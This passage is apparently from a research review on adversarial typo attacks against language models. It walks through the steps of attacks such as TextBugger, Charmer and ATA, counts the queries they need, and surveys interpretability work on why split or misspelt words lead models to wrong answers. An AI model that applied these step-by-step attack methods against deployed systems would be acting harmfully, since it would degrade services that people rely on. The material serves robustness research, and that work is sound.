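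Suppose a 216-word review, about the average length in the film-review data, has 12 sentences of 18 words each, and the attack succeeds after editing three words in the highest-ranked sentence. The attack needs one query for the full review, 12 for the sentences, 18 for the words and 15 for the altered versions, or 46 in total. Ranking every word in the review would take 217 queries before the first edit. Ranking sentences first works for reviews because a single sentence often expresses the opinion. It would work less well on a mathematics problem, where no sentence can be answered on its own.

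In 2018, TextBugger succeeded on 65% to 100% of the film reviews, depending on the service or model, while altering 1.2% to 8.9% of the words. It reached 100% against Microsoft's and Amazon's services. Li and colleagues report times ranging from under a second on a model they ran themselves to 134 seconds on one online service. They note that such services limit free use, so a real attacker would have to keep count of the queries.

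### Charmer: search over positions, not words

Charmer, published in 2024, ranks possible edit positions in the text instead of words. A text of n characters has 2n + 1 positions, counting each character, each gap between characters, and the two ends, so "Hello" has 11.

1. Put a space at each place in turn, or delete the character if it is already a space, and compute the loss.
2. Keep the 20 places with the highest loss.
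3. At each of these places, try every character in the alphabet, as well as a deletion.
4. Keep the version with the highest loss. If the label is still right, start again from step 1 with the edited text, up to the limit on edits.

The loss is the highest score of any wrong label minus the score of the correct one. It rises above zero when the model changes its answer. To attack a chat model, Abad Rocamora and colleagues computed the loss from the next-token probabilities of the tokens that stand for the possible labels.

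This design avoids two weaknesses of leave-one-out ranking. It tests each word with a real character edit, so the ranking measures something close to the final edit's effect. It also repeats the ranking after each edit, so if one word was masking another's importance, the next round can reveal it.

Charmer is a greedy method that takes the best single edit each time instead of searching for the best combination. Checking every combination would be impractical. The film-review sentences in its tests had an average of 214 places to edit and an alphabet of 55 characters, which allows up to 214 × 56 = 11,984 single edits and more than 100 million pairs.

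Even so, the search takes many passes through the model. Each edit takes 214 passes to rank the places and 20 × 56 = 1,120 to choose the change, or 1,334 in all. Charmer needed about 1.5 edits per sentence on BERT, so a typical success took about 2,000 passes. A faster version keeps only the top-ranked place and needs about 270 passes per edit.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues ran all three attacks on the same models: BERT, from 2018, and Llama 2-Chat 7B, from 2023. These are some of the attack success rates:

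| Model | Task | DeepWordBug | TextBugger | Charmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Film-review sentiment | 81.4% | 68.5% | 100% |
| BERT | News topics | 60.5% | 50.9% | 98.5% |
| BERT | Does the sentence answer the question? | 71.6% | 75.8% | 97.7% |
| Llama 2 | Film-review sentiment | 50.8% | 41.9% | 95.5% |
| Llama 2 | Does the sentence answer the question? | 49.9% | 58.9% | 93.5% |

The Llama 2 rows use the faster version of Charmer, with an extra step that first masks each token to find the most important one. Charmer's lead is large, but the attacks didn't have equal query budgets. Running times don't reflect this difference, because a graphics processor can evaluate many versions of a sentence at once. Charmer took 1.27 seconds per film-review sentence on BERT, less than TextBugger's 1.75, but a commercial service would charge for each version evaluated.

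In news items, successful edits were more common near the beginning, where the headline usually is, which suggests that the classifier based much of its decision on the headline.

### ATA: gradients on one model, typos for another

Gan and colleagues designed the Adversarial Typo Attack (ATA) for questions that a model answers with written-out reasoning. Such answers have no short list of labels to compare, so the attack instead measures progress by the probability that the model will reply "Sorry, I'm unable to answer the question." The same sentence works for every question, and the attacker doesn't need to know the right answer.

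1. Compute the gradient of the loss, which is low when that reply is likely, and take the words with the largest gradients.
2. Pick one of these words at random, then a random letter in it, and apply a random typo from the list of allowed ones.
3. Repeat step 2 to produce a batch of candidate questions.
4. Keep the candidate with the lowest loss, and start again from step 1 until the question has the planned number of edits.

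The loss measures how close the model is to giving up, which is only a proxy for the attacker's goal of causing wrong answers. The attack relies on wrong reasoning appearing as the model is pushed towards giving up. The fall in accuracy shows that this often happens, but the attack might find more damaging typos with a loss that measured wrong answers directly.

ATA mostly chose content words. Nouns made up 48.9% of its choices, verbs 16.7% and adjectives 14.9%. It rarely chose function words such as conjunctions and prepositions. In mathematics problems, Gan and colleagues found that it often edited "many", "much", "two", "each" and "total", even after they adjusted for how common each word was. Li and colleagues, however, kept function words in their attack on sentiment classifiers because they found that these words also affected the predictions.

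### Which of these attacks are really black-box

All of these attacks can harm a model whose weights the attacker has never seen, but they differ in what they need for the ranking:

| Attack | What the ranking uses | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | Output score for the label | Black-box, with scores |
| TextBugger (black-box version) | Output score for the label | Black-box, with scores |
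| Charmer | Loss computed from the label scores | Black-box, with scores for all labels |
| ATA | Gradients | White-box on one model, then transfer |
| TextBugger as adapted by Obadinma and Zhu | Confidence stated in the answer | Black-box, text only |
| AdvChar | Explanation shown with the answer | Black-box, with explanations |

DeepWordBug, TextBugger and Charmer are black-box in the usual sense, but none of them works as published on a service that returns only text. ATA's ranking requires access to the model's internals.

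### Counting the queries

Suppose an attacker ranks the words of a 60-word prompt by leave-one-out and then tries 20 edits on each of the top three. The ranking takes 61 queries, one for the original prompt and one for each deleted word. The edits take 3 × 20 = 60 more, for a total of 121.

If the service returns only text and the attacker samples each version 20 times, the total rises to 2,420 queries. If the attacker gets the ranking from an open model, the total falls to 60. An attacker who skips the ranking and tries 18 alterations of every word, as many as Sternfeld and colleagues tried per token in their coding prompts, would need 1,080.

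Ranking words takes more queries as the prompt gets longer. A 600-word prompt takes 601 queries before the attacker has tried any typos, which is why TextBugger ranks sentences first.

### Does ranking pay for itself?

The original papers all report that ranking helps a great deal. In Gao and colleagues' tests, editing randomly chosen words cut the word-based classifier's accuracy by 7% on average, while Replace-1 cut it by 63%. Li and colleagues found that random changes to a tenth of the words succeeded on fewer than 3% of texts, while the white-box version of TextBugger, which ranks words by gradient, succeeded on 80% to 95%. ATA also did far more damage than the same number of random typos.

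These comparisons give the random and ranked attacks a similar number of edits, but not a similar number of queries. The random attack typically submits one altered text, while the ranked attack has already used dozens of queries, or gradients, to choose which words to edit. TextBugger and ATA also test several versions of each edit and keep the best, so part of their advantage comes from this selection rather than from the ranking. A fairer baseline would choose words at random but test just as many versions of each edit.

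Random choice isn't always harmless either. On a set of spam emails, it cut the word-based classifier's accuracy from 96.4% to 67.8%.

For character edits, the fairest of these comparisons is by Abad Rocamora and colleagues. On BERT, with a single edit allowed, they compared places that Charmer had ranked highly with the same number of random places, from 1 to 70. The ranked places gave a much higher success rate at every number tested. However, ranking took an extra 214 passes, enough to try every character at about four more places. A comparison with equal passes would therefore set 20 ranked places against about 24 random ones, and four extra places out of 214 are unlikely to close a large gap. It would set a single ranked place against nearly five random ones, so the advantage there is less certain.

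*Searching for a Search Method* (2020) compared attacks at equal query budgets, although these attacks replaced whole words instead of characters. With a small budget, attacking words in random order was more successful than ranking them by deletion, because ranking used one query per word before the attack began. On two sets of reviews, methods that rank words once did relatively well within a few queries, but slower searches that keep re-testing the whole text eventually overtook them. On a third dataset, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, the benefit of ranking didn't make up for the queries it used.

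The best method therefore depends on how many queries the attacker can make. With very few, it may be better to guess or to borrow a ranking from an open model. With a moderate number, it is better to rank the tokens once, and with many, to use a search like Charmer's.

All of these comparisons used models from 2024 or earlier, so it is unclear whether ranking would help as much against current models. None included models that write code. The most direct test would apply deletions, insertions and substitutions to highly ranked tokens in both text and code models under the same query budget, but none of the comparisons did this.

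### The effect of trying many times

An attacker can also succeed through repetition alone. If each random edit has an independent 0.05 chance of producing a wrong answer, the chance that at least one of 50 does so is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92

An attack that reports a 92% success rate after 50 tries may therefore have found nothing special about the words it edited.

Ranking the words uses queries that an attacker could instead use to try random edits. In the 60-word example, an attacker who skips the ranking can try 121 random edits instead of 60 targeted ones. If a random edit succeeds 5% of the time, a targeted edit must succeed nearly 10% of the time to give the same overall chance of success. For a 600-word prompt with the same 60 targeted edits, the total is 661 queries, and each targeted edit must succeed about nine times as often as a random one.

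Real edits are not independent, however. Some questions are so close to the limit of what a model can do that almost any typo makes it fail, while it answers others correctly despite every edit. Suppose every edit works on the same 5% of questions and no edit works on the rest. The average success rate per edit is still 0.05, but 50 tries succeed on only 5% of questions, not the 92% expected if edits were independent. A study has to report how success grows with the number of tries to show which case applies.

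Random variation in the model's answers causes a similar problem. A model that answers an unedited question correctly 95% of the time has a 92% chance of giving at least one wrong answer in 50 attempts. If a search stopped at the first wrong answer, the last edit it tried would appear to have caused the error. To rule this out, researchers can send the unedited prompt as many times as the edited ones, then retest each successful edit on fresh samples.

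## Why fragmented words lead to wrong answers

A language model can often recover a word from its pieces, so breaking up a familiar token doesn't always change the answer. To find out why it sometimes does, researchers have read the model's internal values at each layer and altered some of them to see how the output changes.

### Embeddings, attention and layers

An embedding is the list of learned numbers that the model looks up for each token. In Llama 2-7B, an open model that appears in much of this research, each list has 4,096 numbers. The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers, 32 in that model, and each layer updates them in two steps. First, attention adds information from earlier tokens to each token's representation. The model gives each of these tokens a weight, and the weights add up to 1, so more weight on one token leaves less for the rest. Then a feed-forward network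 transforms each token's representation separately. After the last layer, the model predicts the next token from the last token's representation.

The embeddings of "re", "t", "r" and "n" reflect thousands of words unrelated to "return", so the model's layers have to rebuild the meaning of "return" before the model can use it.

### Rebuilding a word from its pieces

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, tested how often Llama 2-7B recovers a word from its pieces. They took words that are normally single tokens and split each into two to five tokens without changing the spelling, so "cats" might become "ca" and "ts". Only the last piece can take in information from all the others, so they compared its representation at every layer with the embeddings of all the words in the vocabulary. If the closest match was the original word, they counted it as recovered.

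Recovery of split words began to rise after the fourth layer and peaked at more than 80% around layer 15. When Kaplan and colleagues instead broke the words with typos (a swap, a deletion or an insertion), recovery peaked at about 40%. The model recovered 93% of split words in at least one layer, but only 66% of misspelt ones. The remaining third of misspelt words never came to resemble the intended word, though the model may still have represented some of them in a form that this comparison misses.

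Attention first combines a word's tokens. In two-token words, the second token attended strongly to the first in the first two or three layers, and up to 90% less after that. The feed-forward networks then added the representation of the whole word. When Kaplan and colleagues blocked the additions that carried the word, in about 5% of layers, recovery of the whole word fell from 85% to 18%. Blocking the same number of random additions made almost no difference.

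In a similar experiment, Kaplan and colleagues asked the model to complete "The capital of [country] is" with the country's name split into two tokens. The model got 88% right, compared with 95% when the name was whole. Accuracy fell to 74% when they blocked random additions and to 41% when they blocked the ones that carried the country's name. The later layers look up facts about whatever the early layers have put together, so they often retrieve the wrong fact when the early layers fail to recover the name.

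Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, located the two steps more exactly by copying internal values from one run of the model into another. Llama 2-7B rebuilds "poor" well from "po" and "or" but rebuilds "error" badly from "err" and "or". They copied the second layer's attention output from the "poor" run into the "error" run. Across thousands of similar pairs, this moved the second run an average of 53% of the way towards the first run's word. For pairs that share their first piece, such as "folder" and "food" split after "fo", copying the attention output had almost no effect, while copying the feed-forward output closed 53% of the gap. Attention therefore carries information about the earlier pieces to the last one, and the feed-forward network combines that information with the last piece.

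Kaplan and colleagues describe the second step as retrieving a stored word. Busigin and Pinter disagree because the result changed smoothly when they turned the feed-forward output up or down, with no threshold at which the word appeared. They found the same two steps in all twelve models they tested. The process took one to five layers in most models and five to ten in those with an older way of encoding token positions.

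In one of the study's examples, a single letter split from the end of a word misled the model. Splitting "advanced" into "ad" and "vanced" led to almost the same predictions as the whole word, such as "technology". Splitting it into "advance" and "d" led the model to predict "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" were the start of "draft" or "diet". The second split looks more natural to a person, but it ends with a piece that often begins a new word. The study used only correctly spelled words, so it doesn't establish that typos cause the same failure, though a typo that leaves a single letter as the last piece of a word plausibly could.

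Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, studied the extreme case, where every letter is a separate token. When they blocked attention between letters of the same word from the early layers onward, the models answered far fewer questions correctly. Blocking it only in later layers did much less harm. Longer tokens were generally harder to recover. Qwen2.5-7B recovered 86% of two-character tokens but only 39% of those with five or more characters. Most typos leave pieces larger than single letters, so these figures probably overstate how hard it is to recover an ordinary misspelt word.

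### What happens when the spelling is wrong

A misspelt word is split into several tokens, and those tokens don't spell the intended word. In *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025) tried to find the parts of a model that deal with the misspelling. They gave models a definition, such as "a young swan", and asked for the word ("cygnet"). They then inserted a random character into the most important word of the definition, changing "young" to "youneg", for example. As a control, they split the correct word into the same number of tokens, such as "y" and "oung".

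Tsuji and colleagues looked for neurons, the individual units of the feed-forward networks, that were more active for the typo than for either the clean word or the split one. Switching off the top 0.5% of these in Gemma 2 2B, a small model, reduced accuracy on definitions with a typo from 86% to 73%. But it also reduced accuracy on clean definitions from 100% to 84%, so these neurons aren't dedicated to correcting typos. They acknowledge that their method can't distinguish neurons that repair a typo from neurons that the typo disturbs.

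It is less clear how much the surrounding sentence helps. Tsuji and colleagues found many of these neurons in the middle layers, where a model combines information from the whole prompt, and concluded that wider context is central to the repair. *Word Form Matters* (2025) tested words with scrambled letters and found that context made little difference. Attention from the last piece of a word to the word's own pieces followed the same pattern with or without a surrounding sentence. Both findings could be true if the early layers use only the letters and the middle layers use context to resolve what remains unclear, but neither study tested this.

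In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) found a similar order of events in five models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The effects of repair appeared first at the damaged words, then spread to other positions, and finally reached the position where the model produces its answer. Small models they trained only on clean sequences also repaired damaged ones, so the ability doesn't depend on seeing typos in training.

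Much of the outcome is settled early in the model. Garg and Beck could predict which damaged prompts would fail using only the internal values after the first layer. Given one prompt that failed and one that didn't, their predictor would identify the failure 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For correctly spelled words split into pieces, Busigin and Pinter's equivalent figure was 94%, measured a little deeper in the model.

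### Attention drawn to broken words

When the early layers don't fully repair a word, its pieces remain in the prompt, and later layers keep giving them weight. Zhu and colleagues call this attention diversion. They measure it as the share of all attention that goes to corrupted tokens, averaged over the layers:

| Model | Keyboard errors in 10% of words | Swaps in 10% of words | Swaps in 30% of words |
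|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.7% | 10.1% | 17.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 9.6% | 12.2% | 21.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 14.6% | 18.6% | 29.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 24.1% | 30.7% | 52.7% |

Inserted fillers such as "um" never drew more than 2.5%. Vocabulary size doesn't explain the ranking, since Gemma had more diversion than Mistral even though its vocabulary is about eight times as large.

These shares need a baseline, because correctly spelled words draw attention too. Llama's 7.7% for a tenth of the words is not obviously excessive. A check that Zhu and colleagues ran for a later experiment offers a more useful comparison. Corrupted pieces received 12.1% of attention, against 7.9% in the clean run. The increase is moderate, and some of it may arise because a broken word occupies more positions.

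In Llama, diversion peaked in layers 11 to 15, where the model combines information from across the prompt, and again in the last three layers, 30 to 32, where it prepares its output. In Qwen, diversion was higher overall and rose towards the later layers. In one extreme case, keyboard errors lengthened a mathematics prompt from 48 tokens to 63, and the corrupted pieces received 67% of the attention in Llama's layers 12 to 15, far above the model's average. Llama answered 4, a number it had copied from the problem, instead of 14.

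The amount of diverted attention is a poor predictor of how much accuracy a model loses. Llama had less diverted attention on GSM8K, the mathematics benchmark, than on BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, but it lost several times as much accuracy on GSM8K. When Zhu and colleagues tried to reduce the diversion by scaling down attention to tokens with unusual internal representations, accuracy on GSM8K fell by up to 31 points. They conclude that the model needs the broken pieces to work out the intended word. However, correctly spelled tokens can also have unusual representations, so the method may have hidden other information that the model needed.

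### Is it only the extra length?

Broken words make a prompt longer, and a longer prompt could be harder for reasons unrelated to spelling. To separate the effect of length from that of misspelling, Zhu and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B the same 500 GSM8K problems in five versions. In one version, they added neutral words until the prompt was as long as the misspelt ones. Fragmentation here is the number of new tokens divided by the number of tokens in the clean prompt.

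| Version | Average tokens | Fragmentation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 59 | 0.000 | 69.4% |
| Fillers | 63 | 0.010 | 68.6% |
| Neutral padding | 62 | 0.010 | 66.2% |
| Keyboard errors | 62 | 0.080 | 64.2% |
| Swaps | 62 | 0.079 | 68.2% |

Fillers lengthened the prompt the most but lowered the score by less than one point, which is good evidence that a few extra tokens do little harm. The evidence that fragmentation causes the harm is weaker. Prompts with keyboard errors scored only 2 points below padded prompts of the same length, a difference of ten questions out of 500. Prompts with swaps were just as fragmented as those with keyboard errors but scored higher than the padded prompts. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the swaps don't fit the fragmentation explanation and rely on a larger analysis instead.

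It is also unclear why the losses here were so small. The model lost only 5 points to keyboard errors and 1 to swaps. In the study's main tests, the same model lost 18 and 28 points on GSM8K at the same error rate.

The larger analysis is a regression on 4,160 examples from four models and four benchmarks, all of which the model had answered correctly before the edits. It estimates how the odds of a right answer turning wrong change with each measurement. A one-standard-deviation increase in fragmentation multiplied those odds by 1.93, which would raise a 20% chance of turning wrong to about 33%. The odds ratio was 1.29 for the increase in token count and 1.26 for attention diversion, so fragmentation was the best predictor of the three.

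When Zhu and colleagues put fragmentation and token count into the same regression, the odds ratio for fragmentation rose to 2.84, which would raise the 20% chance to about 42%. The ratio for token count fell to 0.61, as if extra tokens now made failure less likely. This reversal suggests that the two measurements overlap heavily, which makes their separate ratios hard to interpret. Fragmentation is also relative to prompt length, so the same increase in token count produces higher fragmentation in a short prompt. GSM8K problems are much shorter than BoolQ passages and also lost more accuracy, so the 2.84 may partly reflect differences between the benchmarks. The regression does show that answers fail more often when more of the prompt is fragmented, but these prompts usually have more wrong letters as well, and the regression can't separate the two effects.

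In *Antares-Smaug*, Khan and P (2026) found an even closer relationship in a different kind of model, Laya, a small model that reads a text and picks one of several listed options. They ranked 16 kinds of character edit by how much each increased the token count, and again by how much each reduced the number of right answers. The two rankings were nearly the same, with correlations of 0.93 to 0.96 in three versions of Laya, where 1 would mean identical rankings. In one version, adding an invisible space after every character reduced the number of right answers by 72%, while adding a hidden mark that reverses the direction of text but leaves most tokens unchanged reduced it by 2.6%.

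Most of these edits were Unicode tricks that affect far more characters than a typo does, and the edits that added the most tokens often changed the most characters. Laya is also more sensitive to length than the models in Zhu and colleagues' study. Adding a hundred words of harmless boilerplate after the text made the same version lose 17% of its right answers. We therefore can't tell from the correlation whether fragmentation or length caused the losses.

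More fragmentation doesn't always mean lower accuracy. Zhu and colleagues tested Llama-3.3-70B on 100 GSM8K problems containing imitated scanning errors, which replace characters with others of similar shape. These errors caused more fragmentation than swaps did (0.061 against 0.048), but accuracy fell only from 95% to 91%, while swaps lowered it to 79%. At twice the rate of scanning errors, accuracy was 93%. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the model's familiarity with the resulting pieces, which follow subword patterns it has seen. That would also fit the research on rebuilding words, in which some splits work much better than others, but they didn't measure familiarity directly.

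### Restoring the content, the attention or both

Fragmentation changes both what the tokens contain and how the model distributes attention among them. If diverted attention were the main cause of errors, correcting it should recover much of the lost accuracy.

Zhu and colleagues tested this on GSM8K problems with swaps in 10% of the words. They ran the clean and corrupted versions of each problem, matched up the tokens of the two, and then re-ran the corrupted version in three ways:

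1. **Attention restored:** the attention scores came from the clean run, but the token embeddings stayed corrupted.
2. **Content restored:** the embeddings came from the clean run, but the model computed its attention from the corrupted prompt.
3. **Both restored:** the attention scores and the embeddings both came from the clean run.

They measured recovery as the share of the lost accuracy that came back:

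recovery = (accuracy after restoring − corrupted accuracy) / (clean accuracy − corrupted accuracy)

A value of 100% means all the lost accuracy returned, and a negative value means the change lowered accuracy further. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| | Llama | Mistral | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy lost to swaps | 34 points | 24 points | 22 points | 14 points |
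| Attention restored | −41% (−88 to −8) | −25% (−87 to +10) | −59% (−164 to −3) | −164% (−625 to −64) |
| Content restored | +56% (+24 to +88) | +25% (−8 to +56) | −27% (−100 to +15) | +21% (−100 to +83) |
| Both restored | +71% (+41 to +103) | +54% (+17 to +94) | +45% (+9 to +79) | −50% (−300 to +18) |

In Llama, restoring clean attention while the content stayed corrupted lowered the score by a further 14 points, while restoring both recovered 24 of the 34 lost points. Zhu and colleagues explain the harm by saying that the model now attends to the right places, but those places contain the wrong tokens. Clean attention helps only if the content is intact. In all four models, restoring both helped more than the sum of the two separate effects would predict, which is the study's best evidence that the two kinds of damage are linked.

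The individual figures are much less certain. Each is based on 100 problems, and most of the intervals are very wide. In Llama, restoring the content alone recovered 56%. The interval for that figure overlaps heavily with the one for restoring both, so the content may account for most of the damage in that model. Restoring the content alone had no clear effect in Mistral or Gemma.

The restoration was also inexact. Restoring both parts exactly would recreate the clean run and recover 100%, but here the prompt kept its extra positions, and the embedding of one clean token had to fill the places of several pieces. Some of the harm from restoring attention alone may likewise come from combining two mismatched parts of the computation.

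Qwen is the exception. Restoring both left it 7 points worse off than doing nothing, although the interval includes zero. Zhu and colleagues note that Qwen had lost only 14 points, so each problem counts for 7% of the gap. Qwen also combines attention with another type of layer that the procedure didn't restore, which may partly explain the result. It is also unclear whether the result holds beyond arithmetic, because the losses on BoolQ were too small to analyse this way.

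### Why lost numbers do the most harm in arithmetic

The same amount of damage can make one answer wrong and leave another correct, depending on which words it hits. Zhu and colleagues took GSM8K problems that the four models had answered correctly and checked which words the swaps had hit. When a swap hit a number, 77% of the answers became wrong, compared with 33% otherwise. A regression on 237 cases also included the share of corrupted tokens and the amount of attention diversion, but a hit on a number was the only significant predictor of a wrong answer.

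Their explanation is that a quantity usually appears once in a problem and can't be worked out from the rest of the text, whereas if "apples" is misspelt, the model may find the word again in the next sentence. A BoolQ passage also often contains several clues to the answer, which would explain why models lose less accuracy on BoolQ despite more diversion.

However, fragmentation can't be the main reason for this result. Swapping the digits of 48 gives 84, another valid number, and Zhu and colleagues note that such numbers are too short to fragment. The model then solves a different problem, as a person would. These edits violate the usual condition that an edit should preserve meaning, so part of the accuracy lost on GSM8K isn't evidence of how models handle broken words. The 33% of answers that turned wrong without an edit to a number are better evidence.

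Zhu and colleagues also chose which part of the prompt to damage, using problems with an irrelevant sentence added. Breaking words in the relevant part reduced accuracy by 21.0 points, while breaking an equally long stretch of the irrelevant sentence reduced it by 2.5 points, which could be due to chance. The broken words diverted the model's attention in both cases. The relevant parts presumably included numbers, so altered quantities may again explain some of the difference. Even so, the result shows that broken words do little harm merely by drawing attention.

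For an attacker, the important tokens are therefore the ones that carry information found nowhere else in the prompt. In arithmetic these include quantities and words such as "twice" or "each", which fits with the words Gan and colleagues' attack chose most often. In other tasks, a single "not" or "except" can carry such information. Ranking words by deletion should find many of these words, but it doesn't show which ones the model would fail to recover after a typo. The most damaging words to edit are those that the model has trouble recovering and whose information the rest of the prompt doesn't supply.

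### Random and adversarial changes inside the model

The choice of edit matters as well as the choice of word. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared random and adversarial token replacements at the same randomly chosen positions in Wikipedia passages. They used gradients, as in HotFlip, to find adversarial tokens that made the text as hard as possible for the model to predict.

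Adversarially replacing up to 5% of tokens changed about 25% of the text that GPT-2, a model from 2019, then wrote, while random replacement changed 18%. At 30%, the figures were 64% and 57%. Adversarial replacement also did more damage than random replacement in the five other models tested, all from the GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 families.

Chan and colleagues then compared GPT-2's internal representations of the clean and altered texts layer by layer, with up to 30% of tokens replaced. Adversarial replacements changed the representations more than random replacements at the same positions did, so the difference must come from the replacements themselves.

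Typos and random character changes left the internal representations less similar to the clean ones than any other kind of edit tested. But these edits change the number of tokens, so the comparison often pairs different words later in the text, which lowers the similarity by itself. The adversarial test avoids this problem by replacing one token with one other. It is only an indirect guide to typos, though, because an attacker who changes a letter can't choose freely from the whole vocabulary and has to accept whatever pieces the tokeniser produces.

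## Whether split tokens or changed letters do the damage

A typo changes both a word's letters and its tokens, so either change could cause a wrong answer. Researchers can separate the two effects by retokenising the word, which changes only its tokens.

### One string, cut in two ways

*Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (Steger, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of "revolution". A tokeniser with the whole word in its vocabulary normally turns it into one token. If the vocabulary also contains "re", "v", "ol" and "ution", a researcher can give the model those four tokens instead. Both versions spell the same word, so if the model does worse on the second, the spelling can't be the reason. The most extreme split gives every letter its own token.

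An attacker can't normally retokenise a prompt, because a chat service accepts text and tokenises it in the canonical way. To get different tokens, the attacker has to change the text. Retokenisation is a tool for researchers who run the model themselves.

Most studies choose the new token boundaries at random, which doesn't test the worst case. Steger and colleagues describe a search for the tokenisation that most favours a wrong answer, much as Charmer searches for the most harmful character edits.

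### How much accuracy splitting costs

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, tested three models on 20 benchmarks. They retokenised each question in two ways, first by picking at random from all tokenisations finer than the canonical one, then by making every character a token. Each cell in the table gives retained performance (the retokenised score as a share of the normal score) for random cuts, followed by single characters.

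| Benchmark | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 93%, 90% | 86%, 80% | 69%, 52% |
| MMLU | 95%, 90% | 83%, 65% | 73%, 51% |
| BoolQ | 94%, 94% | 78%, 80% | 94%, 87% |
| DROP (questions about a passage) | 99%, 100% | 99%, 94% | 93%, 90% |
| Winograd (what a pronoun refers to) | 77%, 63% | 87%, 83% | 88%, 74% |
| Average of all 20 | 93.4%, 90.8% | 87.7%, 79.4% | 73.1%, 62.0% |

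Qwen kept most of its accuracy on average, although almost every word was split into tokens it had rarely or never seen together. But it failed on some tests. On Winograd, where each question has two possible answers, its accuracy fell from 72.4% to 45.8% when the text was split into single characters, which is no better than guessing. On multiple-choice tests, the share of its score that a model keeps can also overstate how well it does. OLMo kept 51% of its MMLU score, but that left it at 30.4%, only a little above guessing.

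Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation*, found even smaller losses in larger models. When every character was a separate token, Qwen3-30B solved 91.4% of GSM8K problems, compared with 94.1% normally, and Llama-3.1-70B solved 88.3%, compared with 93.6%. When they cut each word at one random place and tokenised the two halves normally, both models stayed within one percentage point of their normal scores.

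Small models lost far more. Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest in the same family, fell from 58.9% to 24.0% with single characters, and Llama-3.1-8B fell from 82.8% to 69.6%. Yang and colleagues found a similar contrast on four sets of multiple-choice questions, where Gemma-2-9B lost 3.5 to 7.8 points and Llama-3.2-3B lost 30.8 to 35.8. Size isn't the only factor, since OLMo-2-7B lost several times as much as the similarly sized Qwen-2.5-7B.

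Results for Llama-3.1-8B allow a rough comparison between typos and split tokens. In the main tests by Zhu and colleagues, keyboard errors in a tenth of the words lowered its GSM8K score by about 26%. In the tests by Zheng and colleagues, random token splits throughout the problem lowered it by 14%. The two studies used different prompts, and some typos may have changed the meaning of a problem. Even so, if splitting were the only cause, typos in a tenth of the words shouldn't do more harm than splits in nearly all of them.

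### Base models and instruction-tuned models

All of these results come from instruction-tuned models, which have had extra training on example requests and answers. Base models, which have only learned to continue text, do much worse. Zheng and colleagues split prompts into single characters and gave them to base versions of OLMo-2 and Llama. The share of words in the replies that were among the 10,000 most common in English never exceeded 32%. One reply to a request for a recipe began "I aam glade tio hear".

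The base model had apparently recognised the words. When Zheng and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B a word in unusual tokens and asked the model to repeat it, the base version succeeded 90.8% of the time and the instruction-tuned version 92.0%. They then showed each version a misspelt word in its normal tokens and a correctly spelled word in unusual ones, and asked which was misspelt. The base version chose correctly 48.2% of the time and the instruction-tuned version 55.8%, while guessing would give 50%.

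Neither the base model nor the instruction-tuned model could reliably distinguish a split word from a misspelt one. Zheng and colleagues conclude that both treat a retokenised prompt as text full of spelling mistakes. The base model continues it in the same style, while the instruction-tuned model has learned to answer fluently whatever the request looks like.

Most of the improvement came from the first stage of instruction tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. It depended on the markers that separate the request from the answer. When Zheng and colleagues trained a small Llama model without these markers, the share of common words in its output was 7%, compared with 79% with them. A model that completes code or text without such markers may therefore be more sensitive to splitting than these benchmark scores suggest.

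### Evidence that splitting does matter

Steger and colleagues report a much larger effect. Randomly chosen tokenisations reduced the accuracy of Llama-1b, a small model trained only on canonical tokens, by 29.8%. But the test set, Language Game, consists of questions about the letters inside words, such as how many times a letter occurs. Splitting changes how directly the model can access those letters, so the result may not carry over to other questions. They had also fine-tuned the model on normally tokenised examples of the same task, and they cite earlier arguments that fine-tuning on small, clean datasets makes models more sensitive to unusual tokens.

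Their results for the larger Llama-8b show how much the task matters. They added three splits for every original token in the question, making it four times as long. Accuracy on Language Game fell by 11.5 points, from 83.8% to 72.3%. On six ordinary multiple-choice sets it fell by only 1.2 to 5.2 points. (The prompts also included ten worked examples, which they left in normal tokens for this test.)

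*Broken Words, Broken Performance* looks at words that a tokeniser splits in unedited text. The study gives each split word a penalty based on how unlikely its pieces were according to the model, given the preceding text, with double weight for nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. In 17 of 28 combinations of task and model, penalties were significantly higher for the questions the model got wrong than for those it got right.

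The number of split words was a significant predictor in only 12 combinations, so which pieces a word breaks into may matter more than how many words break. The extra weight for some kinds of word could also explain part of the difference. On GSM8K, the penalty was a significant predictor for at most one of the four models, while total question length was significant for all four.

The same study includes a case in which replacing a split word corrected the answer. Phi-3.5-mini, a small model from Microsoft, was tested on whether one sentence about ostriches followed from another. It answered incorrectly when the second sentence contained "bury", which its tokeniser splits into "b" and "ury", and correctly when the word was "hide", which stays whole. But "hide" also differs from "bury" in meaning, so the example can't show that splitting caused the error. The study describes bad tokenisation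 as only a weak cause of errors.

*Say Anything but This* (Ayoobi, Armstrong and Mukherjee, 2026) examines the tokens that models write. In more than 11,000 trials, the researchers asked models to replace bracketed words in news articles. Sometimes a model wrote the same word again using different tokens, such as "un", "bel", "ievable" in place of the single token "unbelievable". Ayoobi and colleagues call this a phantom edit and argue that the model had treated a change of tokens as a change of word.

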